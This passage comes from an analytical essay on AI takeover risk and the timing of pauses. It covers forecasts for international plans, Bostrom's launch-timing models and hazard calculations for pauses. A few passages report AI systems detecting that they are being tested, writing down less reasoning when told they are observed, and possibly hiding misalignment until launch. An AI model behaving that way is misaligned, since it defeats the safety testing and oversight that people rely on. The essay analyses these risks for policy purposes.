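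The estimates differ much more for the alternatives to Plan A. For Plan C, Larsen and Kokotajlo put the risk of takeover at about 70%, while Ryan Greenblatt puts it at about 20%. For Plan D, Greenblatt's estimate is 45% and Kokotajlo's is 90%. Greenblatt therefore expects Plan A to lower the risk by 15 to 26 percentage points compared with racing, and Kokotajlo expects it to do so by at least 60. Both recommend Plan A, but they would probably disagree about how much a country should sacrifice to get it, especially if that meant accepting a serious risk of war.

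All these figures are judgements, because there is no record of past intelligence explosions from which to measure how often they end badly. Lifland says he is "very much not confident" in the exact estimates, though he is confident that Plan A is substantially better than Plans B, C and D. Greenblatt's own estimates show how far such judgements can move. In an earlier set of plans with the same letters, Greenblatt (2025) gave a takeover risk of 7% for a Plan A that also relied on strong international cooperation and about ten years of safety work. The lowest estimate for Plan A in *AI 2040* is almost three times as high.

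The distinction between the two readings matters here too. If Washington and Beijing attempt Plan A in 2029, both must have become alarmed enough to admit foreign inspectors, and some of the gap between 28% and 75% may come from that alarm rather than the plan. Lifland does have direct reasons to expect the plan itself to have a large effect. He estimates that the period between AI that automates coding and AI capable of taking over would last about six years under Plan A and one year under Plan D. Safety researchers would put in about a million years of work under Plan A and 200 years under Plan D. But in his estimates, 5,000 times as much work still leaves more than a third of the risk, so he evidently thinks that extra research becomes much less useful after a while, or that much of the danger lies elsewhere.

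The tabletop games can't separate the two effects. About ten of them tested Plan A, and in those the organisers told players at the start that the United States and China had already agreed to something like it. These games went much better on average, but the players never had to persuade a hostile government. The person playing the AI systems also decides whether they are aligned, which settles much of the outcome. The failures are still informative. In roughly two games, governments restricted computing power without making research transparent, and alignment work made little progress. A new administration then lifted the restrictions, and misaligned systems took over.

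Another difficulty is that Lifland's figures are for a plan that starts in 2029. Kokotajlo thinks there is an even chance that companies will have fully automated AI research by the end of 2028, and if they have, the plan may no longer be possible. He now wishes the scenario had shown the United States regulating its own companies first and then inviting China to match it, partly because domestic rules could start sooner.

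Lifland's comparison gives no figures for Plan S, an indefinite halt to frontier development. In AI Futures Project's forum thread, one of the authors told a critic that Plan S "might even be better than Plan A". The authors prefer Plan A mainly because they expect a complete halt to collapse within a decade or so, after which the race would resume with less alignment research done. Kokotajlo says he might switch if he became convinced that such agreements could last for decades. Critics of Plan A worry that chips accumulated during a slowdown would make a later race faster, and the authors' answer is to threaten to destroy the chips. The critic in the thread put the risk at 98% if the major laboratories continue in anything like their present way. He wants to restrict the publication of AI research and expects regulation that lets the research continue to reduce the danger very little. He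 sees little difference between Plan A and Plan D because he considers both nearly hopeless.

### When a forecast changes what it forecasts

Publishing an estimate of the risk can change the behaviour that the estimate depends on. Suppose the risk is 10% with a treaty and 40% without one, and that a higher estimate makes a treaty more likely by frightening people. For simplicity, let the chance of a treaty equal the published risk. If a forecaster expects no treaty and publishes 40%, the chance of a treaty becomes 40% and the actual risk falls to 28%. If she had allowed for her readers' reaction, she would have published about 31%, the only estimate that stays correct after people read it.

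In this example, the estimates of 10% and 40% stay the same however people react, which is another advantage of publishing a risk for each policy. Reactions could still change the risk under a particular policy, though. A frightening estimate might lead governments to enforce a treaty more strictly, which would lower the risk under the treaty as well.

Forecasts of adoption can have a stronger effect, because governments may act only if they expect others to. Suppose two governments will each negotiate only if they think the other probably will. If both believe a forecast that puts the chance of negotiations at 5%, neither will negotiate, but if the forecast is 80%, both will. Either forecast would turn out to be right, so its accuracy wouldn't show that the other outcome had been impossible.

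In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* (2026), Mowshowitz replies "Not with that attitude" to the objections that America or China would never agree to Plan A, and tells anyone who believes the objections to work out an alternative. That is a fair reply to people who treat low odds as a reason not to try, but confidence won't help with the parts of the plan that depend on engineering, such as finding nearly all the chips during inspections. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, quoted in the same post, doubts that Plan A would work as written, but he thinks that attempting it might produce evidence that persuades world leaders to switch to Plan S.

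It is hard to tell how strongly forecasts affect behaviour. Millions of people, including Vice President Vance, read *AI 2027*, the group's earlier forecast of how a race could end in catastrophe, but that doesn't show that anyone in power acted differently. Kokotajlo says people in Washington know what is politically feasible now but are not at all good at predicting what will be feasible once AI has transformed things. Lawfare reports that he has already changed his own estimate of how likely policymakers are to adopt Plan A.

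Forecasters who know that their numbers influence people also have a reason to bias them. Someone who wants a treaty might exaggerate the default risk, or the amount by which the treaty would lower it, and readers would find the second exaggeration harder to detect. *AI 2040* gives Plan A a takeover risk of 19% to 30% and describes the plan as unlikely to happen. This counts in its favour, because its forecasters have an obvious interest in making Plan A look good.

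## How much risk is worth accepting

Two people can agree about the risk under every policy and still choose different policies, because they value the outcomes differently. Suppose Farid and Greta share all of Anna's beliefs about AI, including her estimates of a 20% risk with racing and 8% under a treaty, but the only treaty on offer lasts ten years instead of three.

Farid cares about people who are alive now. They have about 40 years left on average, so roughly one in forty dies each year, and he thinks each year of delay loses 2.5% of the value that powerful AI could bring. Greta also counts everyone who might be born over the next few thousand years. A ten-year delay hardly matters to them, so she puts the loss at 0.1% a year. By the formula that scored Anna's options, racing is worth 0.752 to both Farid and Greta. The treaty is worth 0.615 to Farid and 0.855 to Greta, so he wants to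 race and she wants to sign. Farid would support a treaty of up to about four and a half years, and Greta one of more than a century.

Farid counts only the interests of people who already exist, which is a person-affecting view. Greta also counts the interests of possible future generations, which is an impersonal view.

### A calculation for people alive today

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) works out what follows from a view like Farid's. The paper shocked some of his readers, because his earlier work had stressed the enormous number of future people who would never exist if humanity went extinct. He assumes the person-affecting view without arguing for it, and leaves the impersonal view for later work. He also sets aside possibilities that most educated people would find outlandish, such as that we live in a simulation.

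About 170,000 people die every day, so people alive now are also at risk without superintelligence. Bostrom therefore compares building it to a dangerous operation for severe heart disease, and rejects the more common comparison with Russian roulette. A patient who waits faces a small risk of death each day, and that risk accumulates. The operation might kill him at once, but if it succeeds he gains many healthy years.

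Bostrom starts with a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. Without it, the average person has about 40 years left, since life expectancy worldwide is about 73 and the median age is a little over 30. With it, he supposes that medicine could hold everyone's yearly chance of dying at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, which is about 0.07%. At that rate people would live another 1,400 years on average. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when

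$$(1 - x)\cdot 1400 > 40$$

This holds for any x below about 97%. The risk here is the chance of extinction and excludes futures in which people survive but permanently lose control. Bostrom adds that the tolerable chance of launching a misaligned system could be higher, since such a system might not kill everyone.

The threshold depends heavily on how good success would be. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the threshold would be 33%, or 67% if life afterwards were also twice as good. Commenters on the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* disputed two other assumptions: that everyone would live 1,400 years if the launch succeeded, and that death is the worst possible result of a failed launch. If only one person in a hundred lived that long, the threshold would be about 25%. If a failed launch kept everyone alive for 1,400 years in misery as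 bad as the good life is good, the threshold would be about 49%.

### Waiting for safer systems

In practice people could also launch later, after more safety research. Bostrom's next model assumes that this research cuts the risk by the same proportion every year. Let m₀ be a person's yearly chance of dying before the launch (1/40), m₁ the yearly chance after a successful one (1/1400), p₀ the risk of launching today, and r the rate at which safety work lowers it. Someone who expects a launch after t years can expect to live for

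$$E(t) = \frac{1 - e^{-m_0 t}}{m_0} + e^{-m_0 t}\left(1 - p_0 e^{-rt}\right)\frac{1}{m_1}$$

years. The first term counts the years before the launch. The second multiplies the chance of living to see the launch, the chance that it goes well, and the 1,400 years that follow.

The best launch date is when the reduction in risk from waiting longer equals the loss from people dying during the wait. If the risk is 20% and falls by a tenth of its value each year, waiting a year removes about 2 percentage points of risk. But 2.5% of people die during that year, and four-fifths of them would have gone on to live very long lives if the launch had not been delayed, so the loss is also about 2 points. The two are equal when the risk reaches 18.6%, after about eight months. The table gives the best waits for several combinations.

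| Yearly cut in risk | Risk now 5% | Risk now 20% | Risk now 50% | Risk now 80% | Risk now 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No wait | No wait | No wait | No wait | No wait |
| 1% | No wait | No wait | No wait | 14.3 years | 31.4 years |
| 10% | No wait | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

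The forum version has 14.3 years where the table has 31.4. The lower figure appears to be a slip. A commenter who rebuilt the model noticed the discrepancy, and Bostrom's formula gives 31.4.

Both very slow and very fast safety progress favour an early launch. If the risk is 50% and falls by only 1% a year, waiting a year removes half a point of risk, but the deaths during that year are as bad as about 1.2 points of risk, so waiting is never worthwhile. If the risk falls by 90% a year, it drops from 50% to 5% in the first year and 0.5% in the second, so there is soon little to gain from waiting longer. A long wait is best only when progress is between these extremes and the risk starts high.

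In the model, the best wait gets shorter as the risk falls, so the launch isn't postponed forever. One commenter had worried that it would be, because each new generation would run the same calculation. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, it is 45% after a year, and the best wait has shortened from 9.4 years to 8.4. But Bostrom thinks real decision-makers might keep postponing. The people in charge are seldom very old or very sick, so they may always prefer to wait a few decades, and by then their successors will have their own reasons to wait.

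How much risk is worth accepting depends on how much the risk falls each year. Bostrom tries yearly cuts from zero to 99% and doesn't say which he believes. If the risk is 50% today, raising the yearly cut from 1% to 10% changes the best choice from launching now to waiting nine years.

### Discounting, quality of life and risk aversion

The simple model treats a 1,400-year life as 35 times as good as a 40-year one. Few people think about their lives that way, and Bostrom makes three adjustments.

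Some people care less about what happens to them further in the future. Bostrom's middle setting for this is a discount rate of 3% a year, so a year of life about 23 years from now counts half as much as a year now. By his formulas, the 40-year life is then worth 18.2 present years and the 1,400-year life only 32.6. The highest acceptable risk for launching now instead of never falls from 97% to about 44%. A commenter complained that 1,400 was arbitrary, and that a million or a billion years would have justified launching at once for nearly all values of the other inputs. Bostrom replied that he had picked the number somewhat arbitrarily to make a point about life expectancy. At a 3% discount rate, the choice between these numbers matters little, because a life of a billion years is worth 33.3 present years, barely more than one of 1,400.

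If each year of life after a successful launch is twice as good, the threshold rises again, to about 72%. The better life also reverses the effect of impatience on timing. With a risk of 50% that falls by 10% a year, raising the discount rate from 1.5% to 5% lengthens the best wait from 10.4 years to 12.5 if life is no better after the launch. If life is twice as good, the same change shortens the wait from 7.7 years to 5.7, because an impatient person doesn't want to wait for the better life.

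However good life might become, there is a limit to the risk worth taking without delay, because a better future also makes it more important that the launch succeeds. With a 3% discount rate and a risk that falls by 10% a year, launching at once is the wrong choice under the model if the risk is above about 34%, even for an infinitely good future.

The last adjustment is for risk aversion. Most people would refuse a coin toss that either doubled their remaining life or killed them immediately. Bostrom models this by making each extra year add a little less value than the one before, and he bases the rate of decline on studies of how people value length of life. This lowers the threshold to about 61%.

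With all three adjustments and a 10% yearly cut in risk, the best wait is about 13 months if the risk starts at 20% and 8.4 years if it starts at 50%. The model without the adjustments gives similar results. In both cases, the chance of killing everyone is still 18% to 21% at the best time to launch.

### "Swift to harbor, slow to berth"

Safety research probably won't advance at a constant rate. Until a superintelligent system exists, researchers can study only its weaker predecessors. Once it exists, they can run it under controlled conditions, look for ways it fails and use its abilities in their own work. Bostrom expects a burst of progress at that point, followed by diminishing returns as researchers solve the easier problems. He divides the time before deployment into the periods before and after the system becomes available, and asks how long its owners should hold it back.

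In one of his eight scenarios, the system is five years away and safety work cuts the risk by 10% a year until then. After it arrives, the risk falls at a yearly rate of 70% for 3.6 months, 25% for the next year, 10% for the next five years and 2% after that. If launching the system today would carry a 20% risk, its owners should wait 3.6 months after it arrives and launch at a risk of about 8%. If the risk today is 50%, they should wait 1.3 years after it arrives and launch at about 15%.

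The figures 3.6 months, 1.3 years and 6.3 years recur throughout Bostrom's results for the eight scenarios. These are the times when he assumes safety research slows down. The advice to pause for months or a few years therefore comes largely from the schedule he chose, and a longer period of fast progress would justify a longer pause.

The model's best plan is more radical if people can also choose when the system arrives. In the same scenario, with a risk of 20% today, the best plan is to skip the five years of preparation, build the system immediately and wait 1.3 years before deploying it, because researchers learn faster with the real system. Bostrom sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He doubts that anyone can do much about the arrival date, which depends on technical difficulty and competition, and thinks that small changes to the pause matter more.

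All the danger in this model comes at launch, so researchers can study a finished system for a year with no chance of it escaping or being stolen. That assumption favours hurrying, because if a system is dangerous as soon as it exists, skipping the preparation exposes people to it while they know least about it. Bostrom does consider another danger before launch, which is that nearly finished AI could lead to new bioweapons or a major war. If everyone's yearly chance of dying doubled once the system existed, the best pause would be shorter, falling from 3.0 years to 1.3 in the five-year scenario with a risk of 80% today.

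### Launching when the tests allow it

In Bostrom's last model, unlike in the models described so far, the owners don't know how risky their system is. The risk when the system arrives could be 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99%, and they think each is equally likely. They run a test every time safety work has cut the risk by another fifth. A system with a risk of 30% at that moment fails the test 30% of the time. After each result, the owners use Bayes' rule to update their probabilities and decide whether to launch or keep working.

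They start with an average risk estimate of 50%. If they ran the first test before doing any safety work, a pass would lower that estimate to about 20% and a failure would raise it to about 80%. The tests can separate terrible systems from tolerable ones, but they can't reliably tell a 10% risk from a 20% risk.

Bostrom computed the best policy for each of eight scenarios by working backwards through time in steps of a twentieth of a year. Testing raises expected value in all eight, but never by more than 3.6%. Bostrom attributes the small gains to his having made the tests infrequent and insensitive. In the five-year scenario, testing lengthens the average wait from 1.5 to 3.0 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 15.1% to 11.5%. In another scenario, it shortens the wait from 6.3 to 4.2 years and raises the risk from 15.4% to 16.9%, because good results allow the owners to launch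 sooner.

He concludes that people should choose a rule for responding to evidence rather than a date. That comes close to a conditional pause, and he adds that tests are of little use unless decision-makers are willing to act on them. The model also assumes that dangerous systems fail tests more often than safe ones. But a system that knew it was being tested might behave well until launch, in which case passing would be much weaker evidence of safety. In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström makes a related criticism of Amodei, arguing that a misaligned superintelligence could probably hide its misalignment.

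### Who gains from an earlier launch

Averages hide conflicts between people with different numbers of years left to live. Suppose the risk is 50% today and falls by 10% a year. Bostrom's simple timing formula then implies that someone with eight years left should want the launch today, someone with 40 years left should want it in 9.4 years, and someone with 60 years left should want it in about 12.7 years. If the person with 60 years left decided, only about one in five of those with eight years left would live to see the launch. If the person with eight years left decided, everyone would face a 50% chance of dying, compared with 13% after a wait of 12.7 years.

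People who are poor, ill or miserable also have more reason to hurry, since they would lose less in a failure and gain more from a success. Many theories of justice give extra weight to the worst off, which makes the best launch date earlier. People in poor countries have fewer years left on average, even though their populations are younger, so Bostrom thinks that giving their interests more weight would also favour speed.

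One view of fairness would favour a later launch. It holds that a person who has reached about 70 has had a full life and gains little from living much longer. If so, superintelligence offers less, and young people have the most to lose from an early launch. Bostrom replies that old age seems not worth prolonging because it now brings illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might cure. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. This is good evidence that old people want to go on living, but not that they would risk their grandchildren's lives to do so.

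An old person might accept a later launch for the sake of her grandchildren, and a young person might accept an earlier one for the sake of her parents. Bostrom expects these wishes to roughly cancel out.

### The objections and Bostrom's replies

Bostrom does not endorse a 97% risk. He writes that his analysis is partial and "does not on its own imply support for any particular policy prescriptions", and he lists many ways a pause could backfire that the models leave out. In the discussion under *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he says he would neither argue that the person-affecting view is correct nor endorse it all things considered.

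A commenter questioned a footnote that lets the risk stand for the expected share of humanity that dies. On that reading, a 97% chance that everyone dies is no worse than the certain death of 97% of people, with the survivors living for 1,400 years. Almost anyone would call the second option monstrous. Yet if future generations matter even slightly, the first is worse, because the survivors in the second can have children.

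Bostrom answered that the simple model shows only that a launch would raise life expectancy, and that calling a 97% risk acceptable on that basis would be highly misleading. He also suggested that deliberately killing a random part of humanity may be wrong in a way that allowing technology to progress is not, and that egalitarians would object to leaving some people dead and others with extremely long lives. The commenter replied that the problem remains at lower risks. In the model without discounting, if the risk starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year, the launch comes when it reaches 32%.

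Bostrom's distinction between killing people and allowing them to die explains why the lottery seems so much worse. It does less to justify launching the system, because launching something with a 32% chance of killing everyone is also an act, not just allowing technology to progress.

#### Future generations

Häggström, a mathematician who admires much of Bostrom's work, objects to the paper's choice of subject. He thinks Bostrom's sentence about leaving the impersonal view for later is a way to deny responsibility for reckless conclusions that others will draw from the paper, and he dreads the paper reaching policymakers. Several forum commenters made similar complaints, and one thought the paper was no better than an analysis of what a sociopath should do. Bostrom replied that the person-affecting view might deserve some votes in a "moral parliament", an imagined assembly in which each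 plausible moral theory has delegates. He thinks it is useful to study one element of ethics at a time, and he doesn't claim to be good at staying on message.

The two sides also disagree about what people value. One commenter was confident that almost any politician would call universal infertility a catastrophe, even if everyone now alive had a happy life. Another pointed to falling birth rates, and to a survey in which people didn't find extinction uniquely bad when asked in the plainest way. Bostrom thinks governments come closer to serving their living citizens than to weighing all possible future people equally. That may be true, but people can hold views between those extremes.

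A commenter used Bostrom's model to test an intermediate position. If the risk is 20% and falls by 10% a year, people who care only about themselves should launch after eight months and can expect to live for about 1,120 years. If they would give up a tenth of that for the sake of future generations, they could wait 11 years and still expect about 1,008 years. With the longer wait, the risk of extinction would fall from 18.6% to about 6%. In this model, waiting somewhat too long is only slightly worse for existing people, while launching early is much worse for future generations, so even weak concern for the future favors a much longer wait.

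#### Other routes to a longer life

Several critics thought Bostrom had left out the obvious alternative of extending life by other means. He does say that if people became confident that ageing would slow by 90% within five years, it might make sense to launch in 50 years' time. But although he models safety progress in great detail, he never estimates how likely such a breakthrough is, as one commenter complained.

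If ordinary medicine were about to give people 200 more years on average, the best wait would grow from eight months to over 15 years, assuming a risk of 20% that falls by 10% a year. Even a moderate chance of such medicine would justify some extra delay. Bostrom replied that progress in longevity medicine, or in freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them, would be a good way to lengthen the best wait, but pointed out that hardly anyone signs up for freezing and that longevity research has been slow. He also thinks AI short of superintelligence might speed up such research, which he takes as another reason to have any pause as late as possible.

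#### Consent

Patients decide for themselves whether to have an operation, but Häggström complains that Bostrom's paper doesn't mention consent. He thinks nobody should build superintelligence without the agreement of at least a solid majority of the world's population. He expects that the average person, offered a thousand-year life in exchange for even a 1% chance of dying in an AI apocalypse, would find the offer crazy. If people don't want that trade, launching superintelligence for their own good is a kind of paternalism, and he does not favour it when the risk is 95%.

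Bostrom hasn't answered Häggström directly in the forum discussion, but he did respond to a commenter who said that the paper puts a social planner in the patient's place. He replied that one can analyse the consequences of a choice without settling who should make it. He also expects the people or institutions who decide about superintelligence to be less than fully legitimate, whatever philosophers recommend. This is a fair defence of doing the calculation, but it doesn't resolve the problem with the surgery comparison, which is appealing in large part because we picture a patient who has agreed to the risk.

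### Counting future generations

On the impersonal view, the main drawback of delay is that something other than AI might destroy humanity in the meantime. Bostrom cites his 2003 paper *Astronomical Waste* as showing that even very long delays in technological development can in theory be best if they lower the risk of extinction. He also cites a minimalist model from 2021 that gives a rule for when to end the delay.

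The model sets two kinds of danger against each other. Nuclear war, engineered pandemics and the like are a state hazard, which builds up with the time that humanity spends waiting. Launching superintelligence is a step hazard, which people incur by moving to a more capable system, however long the move takes. The model assumes that a successful launch ends the other dangers. If h is the yearly chance of extinction from other causes, humanity survives both the wait and the launch with probability

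$$e^{-ht}\left(1 - p_0 e^{-rt}\right)$$

This is highest when the chance of a successful launch is growing, in proportion, at exactly the rate h. Until then, each year of waiting adds more safety than it costs, and afterwards it adds less. If p is the risk at that moment, the condition is

$$\frac{r\,p}{1 - p} = h$$

Suppose the risk from superintelligence falls by a tenth each year and the chance of extinction from other causes is 0.1% a year. People should then launch it when the risk reaches about 0.9%. If the risk starts at 20%, reaching that level takes 29 years.

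Bostrom's simple model for existing people uses nearly the same rule, with a person's yearly chance of dying (2.5%) in place of humanity's (0.1%). The best time to launch in that model is therefore after eight months, at a risk of 18.6%. People like Greta and Farid would choose differently without either being mistaken about AI. Someone like Greta would ask the people now alive to wait 29 years for a safer launch, and at today's death rate about 1.8 billion people would die before it. Someone like Farid would accept a nearly one-in-five chance that there are no future generations.

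Greta's patience also depends on the world being fairly safe otherwise. If the yearly chance of extinction from other causes were 1%, she should launch after about eight years, at a risk of about 9%. Bostrom mentions another impersonal argument for speed. Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in 2020 that humanity is already advanced enough to destroy itself but not yet rich enough to spend heavily on preventing it, so faster growth could improve its long-run chances by shortening the dangerous period.

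Sharing safety techniques is risky because a government that fears for its own survival may accept a much higher launch risk than would be best for humanity. A technique that cuts the risk from 25% to 15% might persuade that government to launch immediately, when more cautious people would have kept working until the risk fell to 1%.

### When the benefit is wealth

For Farid, the main benefit of AI is a longer life. If AI mostly made people richer, he would probably accept much less risk. The economist Charles Jones modelled that case in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024). As Bostrom summarises it, a planner who wants the greatest total well-being decides how long to run an AI that speeds up economic growth but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction. The best length of time depends heavily on how quickly the value of extra consumption falls as people get richer.

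Suppose, using invented figures, that an AI raises everyone's consumption by 10% a year and has a 1% chance of killing everyone in each year it runs. Suppose also that people now value a year of life at six times their annual consumption. Running the AI for another year is worthwhile at first, because consuming 10% more every year from then on is worth more than avoiding a 1% chance of losing everything. This stops being true once people value a year of life at ten times their annual consumption. They eventually reach that point because, as they get richer, they have more to lose and less use for extra money.

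How long a planner should run the AI depends on how much people value extra consumption, even when beliefs about AI's dangers and its effect on growth stay the same. If every doubling of consumption adds as much well-being as the one before, the planner should run the AI for 40 years and accept a total extinction risk of about 33%. If every doubling adds half as much as the one before, the planner should switch it off after four and a half years, at a total risk of about 4%.

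Jones also found that the planner should tolerate a much higher total risk if the AI lowers death rates as well as raising incomes, because extra years of life keep their value for people who already have all the money they can use. Bostrom's adjustment for risk aversion is milder than the steeper case above. Under his adjustment, a second doubling of a person's remaining life still adds more well-being than the first. Someone who thinks extra centuries lose their value as fast as extra money does should accept far less risk than is acceptable in his models.

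## When a pause lowers the risk and when it raises it

Anna expected a pause to cut the risk from 20% to 8%, and Ben expected his to raise it to 22%. Both figures were assumptions, but a short calculation shows what someone must believe to expect a pause to lower or raise the risk.

Hazard is the rate at which catastrophe occurs, given that none has happened yet. A hazard of 0.01 a month means about a 1% chance of catastrophe in the next month. Hazard adds up over time, and a total hazard of H gives a probability of catastrophe of 1 − e^(−H). A 75% risk therefore corresponds to a total hazard of about 1.386.

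Let H be the hazard that lies ahead if development carries on, and suppose that all developers stop for τ months. Safety researchers keep working, and their discoveries multiply the hazard ahead by e^(−gτ). Here g stands for safety productivity, or how much a month of research lowers later risk. Existing systems stay in use during the pause and carry a state hazard of h a month. The total hazard is now He^(−gτ) + hτ, so the pause lowers the risk if

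$$H(1 - e^{-g\tau}) > h\tau$$

The left side is the hazard that research removes, and the right side is the hazard that people face while they wait.

Suppose H is 1.386, h is 0.01 per month and the pause lasts 12 months. If research halves H every six months, the pause cuts H to 0.347 and adds 0.12 of exposure, so the risk falls from 75% to about 37%. If research doesn't reduce H, the added exposure raises the risk to about 78%. The table shows the risk after the same 12-month pause for other values.

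| How fast research halves the hazard ahead | h = 0.001 a month | h = 0.01 a month | h = 0.1 a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every 6 months | 30% | 37% | 79% |
| Every 2 years | 63% | 67% | 89% |
| Never | 75% | 78% | 92% |

With h at 0.1, existing systems are so dangerous that even very productive research can't make up for a year of living with them.

Shrinking H and h by the same factor doesn't change whether a pause lowers the risk, because the factor cancels from both sides of the condition. Suppose the default risk is 5% instead of 75%, and existing systems are proportionally less dangerous. The 12-month pause then cuts the risk to 1.7% if research halves the hazard every six months, and raises it to 5.4% if research achieves nothing. If two people put the risk at 5% and 75% but agree about g and the ratio of h to H, they should also agree about whether a pause lowers the risk.

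They may still disagree about whether the pause is worth the delay. Under the assumptions that Anna, Ben and Clara shared, a one-year pause that leaves the rival's chances unchanged has to remove about 1.1 percentage points of risk to justify the delay. When research is productive, the pause removes 38 points if the default risk is 75% and 3.3 points if it is 5%. At 1% it removes only 0.7 points, which isn't enough.

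Someone who thinks nearly all the danger lies in systems nobody has built yet will have a small ratio of h to H, and should favour a short pause even if research is slow. In the example, halving the hazard about every eight years is enough for a short pause to break even.

In the example, the best pause lasts 24 months and lowers the risk to 28%. A pause longer than about eleven and a half years would leave people worse off than no pause, because the added exposure would outweigh the risk that research had removed. This limit exists because the calculation holds h constant. If research also makes existing systems safer at the same rate, a pause of any length helps if gH > h.

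### How productive safety research has to be

Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, works out a fuller version of this calculation in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026). The paper models a company that divides its computing power among serving customers, making its systems more capable, and doing safety research. The model starts when AI can fully automate software engineering and ends when AI outperforms top human experts at virtually every cognitive task. At full speed, this takes 18 months and carries a 75% risk of catastrophe, defined as an irreversible loss of human control over AI. Three-quarters of the hazard comes in the last three months. Safety knowledge lowers both the state hazard and the step hazard of every later system.

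A regulator promises to keep the hazard under a ceiling, which Gan sets at about 0.049 a month for three leading companies together. It also promises that no stage of development will arrive more than 12 months later than it would at full speed, because a rival would catch up with a leader that was delayed any longer.

The company can keep both promises only if safety research is productive enough. Without any safety knowledge, the final system would have a state hazard 57 times as high as the ceiling, so researchers have to halve it about 5.8 times. If the company puts all its computing power into safety research, each halving takes 2.9 months, and the whole task takes at least 17.2 months. The company has 30 months, 18 at full speed plus 12 of permitted delay. If research is less than 0.57 times as productive as Gan assumes, the company can't keep both promises under any policy.

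A policy that Gan calls learn-then-replay comes close to this minimum. For 12 months the company puts all its computing power into safety research. It then develops AI along the same path it would have taken at full speed, but a year later. Computing power quadruples during that year, so development needs an eighth of it instead of half, and the company can put the rest into safety research. The risk falls from 75% to 2% if research is as productive as Gan assumes, and to 8% if it is only 0.69 times as productive. Customers receive no AI services for 30 months and lose 13% of the value they would have had over five years.

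The 75% risk, the 18 months and the 12 months of permitted delay are all AI Futures' judgements. Gan also derives safety productivity from AI Futures' judgement that a system of outside risk assessments and caps would cut the risk from 75% to 40%. He treats that system as equivalent to a 12-month pause and calculates that a month of safety research at the company's usual effort must remove 8.3% of all later hazard. Because the model starts from a belief that a pause would help, it can't be evidence that one would. It is more useful for testing how wrong that belief could be. Learn-then-replay would still keep both promises if safety research were almost a third less productive than Gan assumes, but nobody has measured how productive it is.

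Gan also reran the model with default risks of 25%, 10% and 5%. The productivity needed to keep the promises stayed the same, because he lowered the ceiling in proportion to the risk. If the regulator kept the original ceiling, a lower risk would make the promises easier to keep.

### Whether researchers can learn without newer models

A pause can help only if safety researchers keep making progress while nobody trains more capable models. In 2023, opponents of a pause argued that progress would stall. They said that before GPT-3 appeared in 2020, safety researchers had no general-purpose model to study, so they worked on theory, philosophical arguments and small experiments, little of which has proved useful. They also argued that alignment and capabilities research are so closely linked that neither can do well without the other.

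As Amodei points out, though, researchers can learn far more from today's models. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*, describes safety tests in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra detected about half the time that it was being tested. When testers told it that someone was reading its written reasoning, it wrote down much less. Researchers could study both problems for a long time without training a successor.

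The same findings are also a reason to doubt that safety research would be fast, since it is hard to measure progress on a system that may behave well only when watched. Some companies hope that AI will do much of this research, but Mowshowitz reports in *AI #194* that Astra underperforms on safety research tasks. That would make a pause less productive than those companies hope, but it would also make continuing more dangerous if AI speeds up capabilities work more than safety work.

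Safety knowledge gained from today's systems might also be of little use for stronger ones. In Gan's model, if half of that knowledge becomes useless by the time the final system arrives, learn-then-replay delivers the promised results only if research is more productive than he assumes.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, doubts that people are only a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligent AI, even with AI's help. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. Under the simple condition, a long pause can make up for slow research if the systems in use during the pause are safe enough. Suppose research halves the hazard only every five years. If the state hazard is 0.001 a month, a ten-year pause cuts a 75% risk to 37%, the same reduction as from the one-year pause when research was ten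 times as fast and existing systems ten times as dangerous. If the state hazard is 0.01 a month, the ten-year pause raises the risk to about 79%.

### What piles up during a pause

Another objection from 2023 is that a pause can create an "overhang". Chip factories keep producing and programmers keep finding better methods during a pause, so developers can jump quickly to much stronger systems when it ends. If computing power kept doubling every six months, as Gan assumes, it would be 64 times as large after three years. The simple condition can include this jump as a factor that multiplies the hazard left at the end of the pause. That factor would have to be about 3.7 to cancel the benefit of the 12-month pause with productive research.

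The objection has become more serious since AI systems began helping with AI research, because developers could use the stockpiled chips to run automated researchers as well as to train models. AI Futures has warned that computing power left unused under an international agreement could lead to very fast progress once the agreement ended.

In Gan's model, however, a stockpile of chips can lower the risk. If a company pauses for 12 months at the start of the period and safety research achieves nothing, the risk still falls by 4.7 percentage points. The company has four times as much computing power when it resumes, so it passes through the later stages faster and spends less time with dangerous systems in use. A pause of this kind raises the risk only if it starts after month 12.8.

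This result won't reassure people who worry about an overhang. They fear that faster progress leaves less time to test each system and adapt to it, but the model assumes that the danger of each step depends only on how far capabilities advance, not how fast. Gan acknowledges that a faster catch-up could add risk if hazard rises more than in proportion to speed.

Developers can also limit the jump by restarting slowly. If Gan's company spends a 12-month pause on safety research and then repeats its original path with a smaller share of computing power, the risk is 15%. If it starts the same kind of pause six weeks later and resumes with its full share, the risk is 20%. Most of the difference presumably comes from the restart. A company could choose the slower restart by itself, but if the pause ended because a treaty had collapsed, it would be racing and would probably use all its computing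 power.

Some proposals would prevent the stockpile from forming. *We're not ready* describes an ideal global pause that would also stop developers from building more hardware for large training runs and inventing algorithms that make AI more capable. The pause would end when developers clearly knew how to advance AI to some further point at negligible catastrophic risk, and would start again before they went beyond that point. Plan A lets companies keep developing AI part of the time, so it relies on each country's ability to destroy the other's new chips.

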